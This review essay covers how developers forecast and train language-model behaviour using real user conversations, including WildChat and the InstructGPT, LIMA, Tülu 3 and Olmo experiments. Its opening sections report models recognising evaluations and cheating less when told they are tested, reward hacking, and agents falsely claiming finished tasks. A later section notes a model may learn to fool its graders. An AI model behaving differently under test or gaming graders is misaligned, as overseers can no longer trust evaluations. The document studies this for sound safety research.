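A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in deployment, in which case its score is a poor guide to deployment behaviour. Williams and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For ordinary tests, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Most of these were recognisable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

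GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed a similar difference. Metagaming, which is reasoning about how others oversee or grade the model, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones and 76% of tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) points out that reading a model's reasoning can undercount such cases, because the model may act on a suspicion it never writes down. Asking copies of the model to classify transcripts partly avoids this problem.

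Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. When the task included an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7% of attempts, while cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

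*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real situations, so these tests made them look less safe than they were. Stating that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective and stating an incorrect one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. Peralice's added line may have worked because it hinted at the objective by mentioning behaviour, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

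*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) found that what a model thinks is being tested also matters. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety. A low rate of test recognition therefore removes one source of distortion, but a model that mistakes a test for real use can still behave differently in deployment if the test situation is unlike the real one.

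### Agentic tasks with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, whose results depend on files, networks and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They took about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5, then unreleased, redo the final turn of each. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. If GPT-5.5 ran the same command as GPT-5.4 had, for example, the simulator could return the same output.

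To check realism, they showed a model a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the model could not tell the two apart. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper does not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour in real use. The old session is less helpful the more the new model's approach differs from it.

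### Why rare failures need very large samples

Suppose that a behaviour occurs with probability p in each reply, independently of the others. The chance that it never occurs in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the sample must be large enough that

$$e^{-np} \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

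By the rule of three, if a behaviour never appears in n replies, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. If it never appears in 100,000 replies, for example, its rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000.

Estimating a behaviour's rate takes far more data than finding one example of it. With k observed cases, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so reducing it to 10% requires about 100 cases.

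| True rate | Replies for a 95% chance of one case | Replies for about 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 20 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

OpenAI says the rarest behaviours its experiments can detect occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages. Most of its samples contained about 200,000 conversations. A behaviour that rare would appear once on average in a sample of this size, and 37% of such samples would not contain it at all. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about ten times a day in a product that sends a hundred million replies daily.

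The limit is higher for behaviours that nobody thought to look for, because an audit might miss a single case. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would detect any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for chance and for as many as ten new types, they could rule out only types that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

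Developers can learn more from the same number of replayed conversations by including more that are likely to cause problems, then giving each of these a lower weight to correct for the selection. Weighting can't make up for tools or requests missing from the old conversations, so OpenAI still uses adversarial testing for rare and severe failures.

### Replacing private traffic with WildChat

Outsiders cannot run this test on ChatGPT's private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a substitute that anyone can use. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat with five OpenAI models and compared the results with real-world rates of misalignment. Outsiders may also get more chances to inspect OpenAI's own evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of limited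 access for the nonprofit's staff, starting in December 2026.

For the three models in the main study, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic. That is a fairly small loss of accuracy, given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years out of date and about two-thirds had no more than two user messages. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual forecasts could be much further off than the average, however. Across all five models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 means between about 1 and 110 in 100,000.

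Forecasts were worst for six behaviours connected with agentic work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that raw errors for these were about 37 times those for other behaviours. Since the average error over all the misalignment behaviours was only 3.6-fold, a few extreme misses probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. External auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When the graders couldn't see it either, the average error rose only to 4.0-fold, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

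### A good test is not necessarily good training data

The WildChat comparison is the clearest evidence that recent real traffic makes a good test. Only the conversations changed, while the graders and candidate models stayed the same. Conversations closer to current use gave better forecasts. None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on the replayed conversations, so they don't show whether real traffic also makes good training data. The simulation also discards the old model's replies, which supervised fine-tuning on raw logs would train a model to reproduce.

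A developer could use the same stream of conversations for both training and testing, since these users had allowed OpenAI to improve its models with their data. Williams and colleagues do not report whether the candidate models had already trained on any of the replayed conversations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 new conversations but only 20 of every 100,000 that it trained on. If half the test conversations were in its training data, the forecast would be 60 per 100,000 instead of 100. The check after release would reveal the error, because the model cannot have trained on conversations that took place later. Splitting the training and test conversations by user and by date would prevent it.

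Training a model on March's traffic and testing it on April's prevents it from memorising the test conversations, but the two months contain much the same kinds of request. The test is therefore suitable for forecasting the next month's behaviour. A fair comparison of production-like and curated training data would still need a crossed design, in which models trained on each kind of data are tested on both kinds.

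Training on the failures that the test finds can help. OpenAI found that improving a model on evaluations derived from real incidents also made it safer in use. But if the graders' verdicts become the training signal, the model may learn to misbehave in ways that the graders miss. The forecast and the measured rate after release would then both fall and still agree, while the true rate of misbehaviour stayed higher. To detect this, developers need people or a different grader to check a sample of the conversations.

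## Customer prompts against curated instruction sets, 2021 to 2023

In 2022, OpenAI ran the first large comparison between models trained on customers' prompts and models trained on curated tasks. It started with its pretrained model GPT-3, whose behaviour it had tried to improve a year earlier with a very small curated dataset.

### Eighty examples of chosen values

OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) reported that fewer than 100 examples could change how GPT-3 handled sensitive topics. Solaiman and Dennison describe the experiment in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). They chose eight categories, including health, terrorism and political opinion, and wrote a position for each. The position on health was that the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. A professional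 writer then answered 80 questions in line with these positions. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and ten targeted categories where the model had done badly.

The test had 40 new questions, and human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the average rose from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.38 to 3.58 on political opinion, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Larger models improved more than smaller ones. The largest model lost no more than about two points on any of 18 tests of general ability, such as arithmetic and trivia.

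Solaiman and Dennison counted 34 test questions, out of 40, that had no similar question in the training data. They suspected that fine-tuning had drawn out behaviour already present in GPT-3's pretraining text.

They also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to check whether any well-written text would have the same effect. The control models' outputs were less toxic than the original GPT-3's but more toxic than those of the models trained on chosen values. The control passages were not answers to questions, so some of the improvement in ratings may have come from learning to answer a question, whatever values the answers expressed.

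The raters saw only answers to direct questions about the chosen topics. OpenAI listed robustness to real-world prompts as an open question, and in its next project it trained on customer prompts.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of its prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try out models. The team left out requests sent by customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get on the Playground. The prompts were therefore production-like, but they didn't come from production traffic. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% for classification or answers to questions.

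Training had three stages, each with its own prompts. About 40 contracted labellers wrote answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt for the reward model. The last stage was reinforcement learning against that reward model, during which the standard version of InstructGPT also trained on some pretraining text to preserve its other abilities.

| Stage | Training prompts | Share from customers |
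|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11% |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 100% |

Labellers wrote the remaining prompts. Customers had rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so the team needed another source of them to train the first version.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons on prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Labellers also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

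### The comparison with FLAN and T0

FLAN and T0 are curated collections of existing language datasets, with a written instruction added to each task. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%, each with a margin of error of four points.

Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification, while most customers wanted open-ended writing. It is also hard for such datasets to match the variety of inputs that real users send.

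The test favoured InstructGPT, since the test prompts came from the same platform as its training prompts, although from different customers. A second test used prompts that customers had written for the ordinary GPT-3, and InstructGPT beat GPT-3 there too. But the team compared InstructGPT with FLAN and T0 only on prompts written for InstructGPT models.

The models also differed in training method. The FLAN and T0 models had only supervised fine-tuning, while InstructGPT was also trained with rankings and reinforcement learning. Later experiments by Kirk and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can itself improve performance on unfamiliar prompts.

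The paper also compares each model with OpenAI's own SFT model. This is fairer because the SFT model was trained only on the labellers' written answers.

| Model (all 175B) | Win rate against OpenAI's SFT model |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 26.8% |

All the models in the last two comparisons were trained by supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI's SFT model clearly won with about 13,000 examples, against a million for the FLAN and T0 models. A poor choice of checkpoints is unlikely to explain this, because OpenAI picked the FLAN and T0 checkpoints that its reward model scored highest on validation prompts, which should have helped those models on the test.

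However, labellers wrote 89% of the SFT model's prompts, so much of the advantage over FLAN and T0 had appeared when customers had supplied only a small share of the training prompts. Some of the labellers' prompts imitated uses that customers had described when applying for access, so they may have resembled real requests. Labellers also wrote new answers for the SFT model, whereas FLAN and T0 took theirs from existing datasets.

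*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) compared public instruction datasets using only supervised fine-tuning, and cut the largest to 100,000 examples. This removed differences in training method and reduced differences in size, but the datasets still differed in both prompts and answers.

### New labellers and public benchmarks

To check whether InstructGPT had simply learned the preferences of the 40 people who trained it, the team hired other labellers who had produced no training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did. In a related test, the team divided its training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The new labellers came from the same contracting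 firms as the training labellers, so the change in evaluators was fairly small, and the results are weak evidence of how customers themselves would have judged the answers.

Public benchmarks differed more from the training data. The table gives scores for the 175B models on a scale from 0 to 100. Only the TruthfulQA prompts included worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
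|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful, informative answers) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model much more truthful on TruthfulQA but worse at several older tasks. Adding pretraining text recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation, but little of it on DROP. Part of the loss may be due to the format of the answers, since SQuAD, DROP and the translation benchmark score an answer by its overlap with a reference text, and a wordier answer overlaps less.

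The table of benchmark results omits the FLAN and T0 models, which might well have scored highest on tasks so similar to their training data. The experiment therefore compares both kinds of model on customers' prompts but not on curated tasks.

InstructGPT also showed signs of generalising to inputs that were rare in training. Over 96% of its training data was in English, yet it could sometimes follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. It often replied in English to instructions in another language. Ouyang and colleagues illustrated these abilities with hand-picked prompts and did not measure how often they appeared.

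### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Meta and several universities tested how little fine-tuning data a strong model needs. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning adds little knowledge or ability and mainly teaches a model which style and format to use with people.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from an existing task collection. The researchers wrote the other 200. Many of the prompts were real questions that people had asked other people rather than a chatbot. The team selected answers to suit an assistant. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only highly rated answers of moderate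 length and removed any written in the first person.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, compared with 46% for Anthropic's Claude, 58% for Google's Bard and 65% for OpenAI's DaVinci003. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%. The other systems also had different base models from LIMA, and some may have been trained on large numbers of real user prompts.

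The comparison with Alpaca 65B was better controlled. LIMA and Alpaca both started from LLaMA 65B and used supervised fine-tuning, but Alpaca was trained on 52,000 synthetic examples. The workers tended to prefer LIMA. This result favours careful selection over bulk synthesis, but it does not test production-like data because both datasets were curated.

The test was also closely connected to the training data. One group of the researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the groups had been in contact and that their prompts reflect shared ideas. They separately graded answers to 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, and 20% failed, compared with 12% in a random sample of 50. With so few prompts, this difference could easily be chance.

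### Diversity, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues trained smaller 7B models on different datasets to find out which properties of the data mattered. They had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of diversity, the researchers compared 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The more varied Stack Exchange data gave significantly better results, though the researchers note that the two sites differ in more than variety.

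In a test of data quality, a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange data received an average grade half a point higher than one trained on unfiltered data. The filters selected for style as well as quality, so the gain may come partly from the model sounding more like an assistant.

Repeatedly doubling the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data, up to sixteen times the starting size, brought no improvement. This suggests that more examples from a single source add little to helpfulness as judged by ChatGPT, though more examples from new sources might still help.

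A further experiment tested LIMA in live conversations, although all 1,000 of its training examples contained only a single question and answer. It failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46. Each version had only ten test conversations, but the change is large. A few examples of a missing format can evidently matter more than thousands more of a familiar one.

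Small numbers of examples worked less well for safety. With 13 training examples of harmful or toxic requests, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. When one user asked what to put in a neighbour's dog's food to make it sleep, LIMA suggested a drug.

Later work weakened the broader hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and measured them on standard benchmarks instead of by general preference. Performance kept improving, roughly as a power law in the number of examples, and they called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". The disagreement with LIMA comes partly from the choice of measure, since a model can reach its best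 conversational style long before its reasoning stops improving.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) states the hypothesis more precisely, in terms of how long a program must be to get good performance from a model. Fine-tuned models needed much shorter programs than pretrained ones to reach the same strong performance. By this measure, pretraining can give a model an ability that is hard to use until fine-tuning makes it easier.

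### Imitating ChatGPT

LIMA's results were based mostly on which answers people and models preferred. The same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such preferences could be misleading. They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, a cheap method that several groups claimed could nearly match ChatGPT.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) describes a broad fine-tuning dataset and a targeted one. The broad dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, was largely production-like. It combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online with about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. The targeted dataset, NQ-Synthetic, was built for Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. The researchers took ten questions and answers from the benchmark's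 validation set and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style. One of the ten questions was "who plays the medical examiner on hawaii five-o?", with the answer "Masi Oka".

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best broad model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Factual accuracy showed the opposite pattern.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B, Natural Questions | LLaMA 13B, Natural Questions |
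|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix (broad) | 10 | 15 |
| NQ-Synthetic (targeted) | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, 11 points above LLaMA 13B. Fine-tuning on the targeted data closed 7 of those points, while fine-tuning on the broad data widened the gap. The broad data also did not improve scores on tests of general knowledge or coding. Adding more of it did not help, but larger base models did better.

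The raters seem to have responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA model without imitation training did so 13% of the time, and the model with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. Imitation training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss factual errors in such answers. Learning ChatGPT's style had some practical value, because the imitation models also picked up some of its caution and produced less toxic text.

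ChatGPT wrote the answers in both datasets, but one contained long conversations on many subjects and the other short factual answers in the format of the test. On Natural Questions, only an exact match earns credit, so a model that had learned to reply in paragraphs could lose points without losing any knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between conversational training and the benchmarks. They also note that they tried only supervised fine-tuning and simple ways of collecting data.

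They concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little to a model's knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues later qualified this, finding that suitable fine-tuning made models much better at using new knowledge to answer questions that require several steps. Training on a stronger model's answers also remained common. Tülu 3, for example, used answers from GPT-4o.

### What the comparisons could not separate

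Each of the main comparisons changed something besides the source of the prompts.

| Comparison | Difference in prompts | Other differences | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT and FLAN or T0 | Customers' and labellers' requests against curated tasks | Answers, rankings, training method | Customers' prompts |
| OpenAI's SFT model and FLAN or T0 | Mostly labellers' requests against curated tasks | Answers, number of examples | Customers' prompts |
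| LIMA and Alpaca | Selected and hand-written against synthetic | Answers, number of examples | Researchers' and Reddit prompts |
| ShareGPT-Mix and NQ-Synthetic | Mostly users' requests against generated questions | Length and format of answers, number of examples | Factual questions |

The InstructGPT experiment is good evidence that a million examples of easily scored tasks prepare a model poorly for the open-ended requests that customers send. On a narrow factual test in the imitation study, however, designed questions worked better than a large collection of real conversations. In both cases, the data that worked better was closer to the test in its tasks and format. Neither result shows that a prompt is more useful for training because a real user wrote it.

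To test that, researchers would need a crossed design, in which the same labellers answered both customers' prompts and designed ones, but none of these studies used one. Later experiments came closer by adding real conversations to a training mixture, or removing them, while leaving the rest unchanged.

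## Adding and removing real conversations: the Tülu 3 and Chatbot Arena experiments

Several teams have published the results of removing real conversations from a training mixture or adding more. Many of those conversations came from WildChat, so the results depend partly on who used its chatbots and what they asked.

### WildChat's users and their prompts

Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat through two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts demonstrations of AI models. Users needed no account, but they had to consent twice, first on an opening page and then in a pop-up about publication. The conversations came from 204,736 IP addresses, with the largest shares in the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%). Just over half of the turns were in English.

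These users were unrepresentative of the public. Zhao and colleagues suspect that most worked in or around IT, since those are the people who visit Hugging Face. They also suspect that anonymity attracted some users who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat and 0.01% in the synthetic Alpaca data. Nearly nine in ten of the flagged turns were sexual. In a sample of English conversations, users asked for creative writing or other writing help in 62% and for code in only 7%.

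In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 139,535 WildChat sessions that opened with a request, from 7,955 users who had each started at least four. A group of 2,032 users, each active over at least 15 days, started 42% of the sessions. Users typically settled on a way of phrasing requests within a few sessions and reused it for very different tasks, so the logs contain far fewer independent ways of phrasing a request than they do prompts.

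WildChat's prompts are much longer than most written or synthetic ones. They average 296 tokens, compared with 20 in Alpaca, 33 in Open Assistant (written by volunteers) and 110 in Dolly (written by experts), though some extremely long messages inflate the average. Many prompts are also vague. One user typed "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" without saying what they wanted to know. Others mixed two languages in a message, or changed topic, for example asking whether it was wrong to feel depressed and then requesting PHP code.

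Zhao and colleagues compared the coverage of different datasets by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 7B on the opening prompts of each and measuring how well it predicted the prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT prompts better than any other copy that had not trained on them, and came close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. Real prompts seem to cover much of what dataset designers think to ask, but the experiment did not measure how well the models answered those prompts.

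They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on raw WildChat conversations, including the chatbot's replies. The model scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers are graded by GPT-4. Vicuna, which was trained on ShareGPT, scored 6.13. Fine-tuning on unfiltered logs can evidently produce a working chatbot, but ShareGPT also consists of real conversations, so we can learn little about curated data from this comparison.

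### Tülu 3 without its real conversations

Lambert and colleagues repeated the supervised fine-tuning of their 8B Tülu 3 model several times, each time leaving out one type of data. In one run, they left out WildChat to test its value. WildChat supplied 100,000 of the 939,344 prompts, or 11%. The persona data, which GPT-4o had written to teach maths, coding and precise instruction-following, supplied about 30%.

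| SFT data | Average of 12 scores | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 31.5 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 31.8 | 95.2 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 30.1 | 93.9 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 23.5 | 93.5 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 12.4 | 71.0 | 32.6 | 74.7 |

Removing WildChat lowered the average score by 1.2 points, and removing the persona data lowered it by 1.5. Without WildChat, ten of the twelve scores fell, most by a point or two. AlpacaEval 2, the test of open-ended chat, fell the most and accounts for about a third of the total loss. Without the persona data, eight scores rose slightly, but IFEval fell by 19 points. Excluding IFEval, the average hardly changed.

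The drop of 1.2 points is probably real, since five runs of the full mixture with different seeds varied by only 0.3. It may be slightly exaggerated, because the 60.1 in the table equals the best of those five runs. The drop from their mean is 1.0.

IFEval favours the persona data, which covers the same types of constraint. AlpacaEval 2 is less closely tied to WildChat, because its prompts come from several other public datasets, but it may favour WildChat's responses. The Tülu team used only WildChat's GPT-4 conversations, and about half of those were with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. AlpacaEval 2 normally uses the same version to write the reference answers and judge the comparisons. Removing WildChat removed both the real prompts and GPT-4's responses, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

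Removing WildChat raised the safety score by 2.1 points, perhaps because some of its conversations show a chatbot complying when it should have refused. In WildChat as a whole, one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's restrictions) appears 3,903 times, and a toxicity classifier flagged the responses to 62% of those attempts. A less likely explanation is that safety examples then made up a larger share of the data, since removing the persona data, which has nearly three times as many prompts, raised the score by only 0.8 points. Lambert and colleagues do not test whether the WildChat conversations lowered safety in this way, and a two-point change from one run could also be partly chance.

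The team did not top up any of the reduced mixtures to the original size. It separately found that average performance kept improving as it used more of the SFT mixture, so removing almost any 100,000 examples might have lowered it. A fairer test of real conversations would have replaced them with the same number of synthetic ones.

### Repeating the test with Olmo 3

A year later, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), also at the Allen Institute for AI, ran the opposite test in *Olmo 3*. They started from a base mixture and added one kind of data at a time, separately for a chat model that answers directly and a "thinking" model that writes out its reasoning first. The table shows some of the results.

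| Training data | Average | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model: base mixture | 29.0 | 5.8 | 61.7 | 50.0 |
| Base and WildChat | 30.9 | 19.2 | 59.7 | 51.9 |
| Base and instruction-following data | 30.7 | 5.5 | 74.1 | 51.4 |
| Thinking model: base mixture | 39.2 | 19.0 | 35.7 | 52.4 |
| Base, WildChat and Open Assistant | 44.2 | 38.5 | 48.8 | 58.3 |
| Base and persona instruction-following data | 45.9 | 34.2 | 70.4 | 64.1 |

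Of the eight additions the team tried, WildChat raised the chat model's average score the most, but nearly 90% of that gain came from AlpacaEval. The average of the other seven scores rose by only 0.3 points. As in Tülu 3, data built for precise instruction-following improved IFEval scores but not chat performance.

The thinking model gave a different result. Its base mixture was 100,000 examples from a dataset of maths, science and coding problems, and almost any broader data made it better at chat. Synthetic persona data raised its AlpacaEval score by 15 points, compared with 20 for the real conversations in WildChat, and raised its overall average by more than WildChat did. WildChat's lead of about 4 points on AlpacaEval is larger than the standard deviation of 1.2 that Ettinger and colleagues found when they repeated evaluations. Even so, synthetic prompts could have provided most of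 the improvement in chat that this model gained from WildChat.

The team had replaced WildChat's replies with new ones from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Real prompts can therefore improve chat performance without their logged responses. But a different model, QwQ-32B, answered the persona prompts, so differences in results between the two sets of prompts may come partly from the models that answered them.

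The Olmo team also edited the real data, removing requests that the model could never fulfil, such as those for images, and thinning out greetings, which it says improved the model's behaviour in informal tests. Role-play was a bigger problem. In an intermediate set of 57,819 general prompts for reinforcement learning, drawn partly from a newer version of WildChat, a fictional character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times. The team limited each character to ten examples. Matching the proportions of real use would have meant training the model heavily on a few users' role-play.

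Real conversations made up a modest share of the final recipes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 chat data, lists 302,406 WildChat examples among about 2.1 million for supervised fine-tuning, or 14%. For the thinking model, the share was under 4%.

Another experiment suggests why developers keep some chat data even when they care mostly about other skills. When the Olmo team used reinforcement learning on instruction-following alone, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Training on a mixture that included general chat kept AlpacaEval high and reached a similar IFEval score. The specialised runs earned higher rewards during training than the mixed run, but did not reliably score higher on the benchmarks.

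### WildChat prompts in preference data

The Tülu 3 team also tested WildChat prompts, paired with new responses and judgements, in the DPO stage of its 8B model. Adding WildChat prompts that the model had already seen during supervised fine-tuning raised the average score from 61.83 to 62.27. Adding unseen WildChat prompts as well lowered it to 61.55. In a different mixture, unseen WildChat prompts raised the average from 61.59 to 61.76.

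Lambert and colleagues conclude that WildChat prompts generally help and that the reused ones work better, but the differences are too small to support much confidence in either claim. Their results table appears to list the best mixture twice, with averages of 62.27 and 61.25, a gap larger than any of the effects just described. In a comparison across several datasets, unseen prompts did slightly better than reused ones. WildChat supplied about 10% of the final preference data for the 8B model and 33% for the 70B model, including 82,783 unseen prompts.

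Persona data was less useful in preference tuning than in supervised fine-tuning. Persona preference pairs for instruction-following improved IFEval scores, but those for maths and code did not improve the skills they targeted.

The preference stage as a whole affected chat performance far more than WildChat did. It raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 21 points, from 12.4 to 33.5, whereas removing WildChat from supervised fine-tuning lost 5 points.

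### Comparing and filtering preference datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared Tülu 3's preference data with four other public datasets. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on Tülu 3's SFT data, then applied DPO with each preference dataset separately, using the same training settings. The table gives some of the scores for Llama.

| Preference data | Average of 14 scores | IFEval | GSM8K (maths) | HumanEval (code) |
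|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 57.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 67.2 |
| ORPO mix | 52.1 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 71.6 | 78.5 | 61.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 59.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 70.7 |
| UltraMix (filtered from all five) | 56.0 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 69.1 |

Tülu 3's dataset was the best of the original five on average and by far the best for instruction-following. The ORPO mix, a public collection named after the training method, did best on grade-school maths. Code-Preference-Pairs did best on code but lowered Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55 to 45. Qwen had no such loss, so the side effects of narrow data depended on the model. Tülu 3's lead may be partly due to its size, since it had about 270,000 pairs and the ORPO mix had about 40,000.

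Djuhera and colleagues then checked the pairs with an independent reward model. In every dataset except the one for code, its ranking matched the recorded preference for only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches may be errors by the reward model, and others may involve two responses of nearly equal quality.

The team built its own mixture, UltraMix, by filtering all five datasets. The first version kept only pairs whose prompt a judge model rated good or excellent and whose preferred response scored higher with the reward model. It slightly beat the Tülu 3 data on average but did worse on instruction-following and code. The team then added 17,000 maths and coding pairs, followed by 3,000 pairs whose prompts asked for information or reasoning and were rated only average. The last 3,000 made up under 2% of the final mixture but raised Llama's average from 55.4 to 56.0 and its IFEval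 score from 80.2 to 81.1. The final UltraMix was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data and gave all eight models tested a higher average score.

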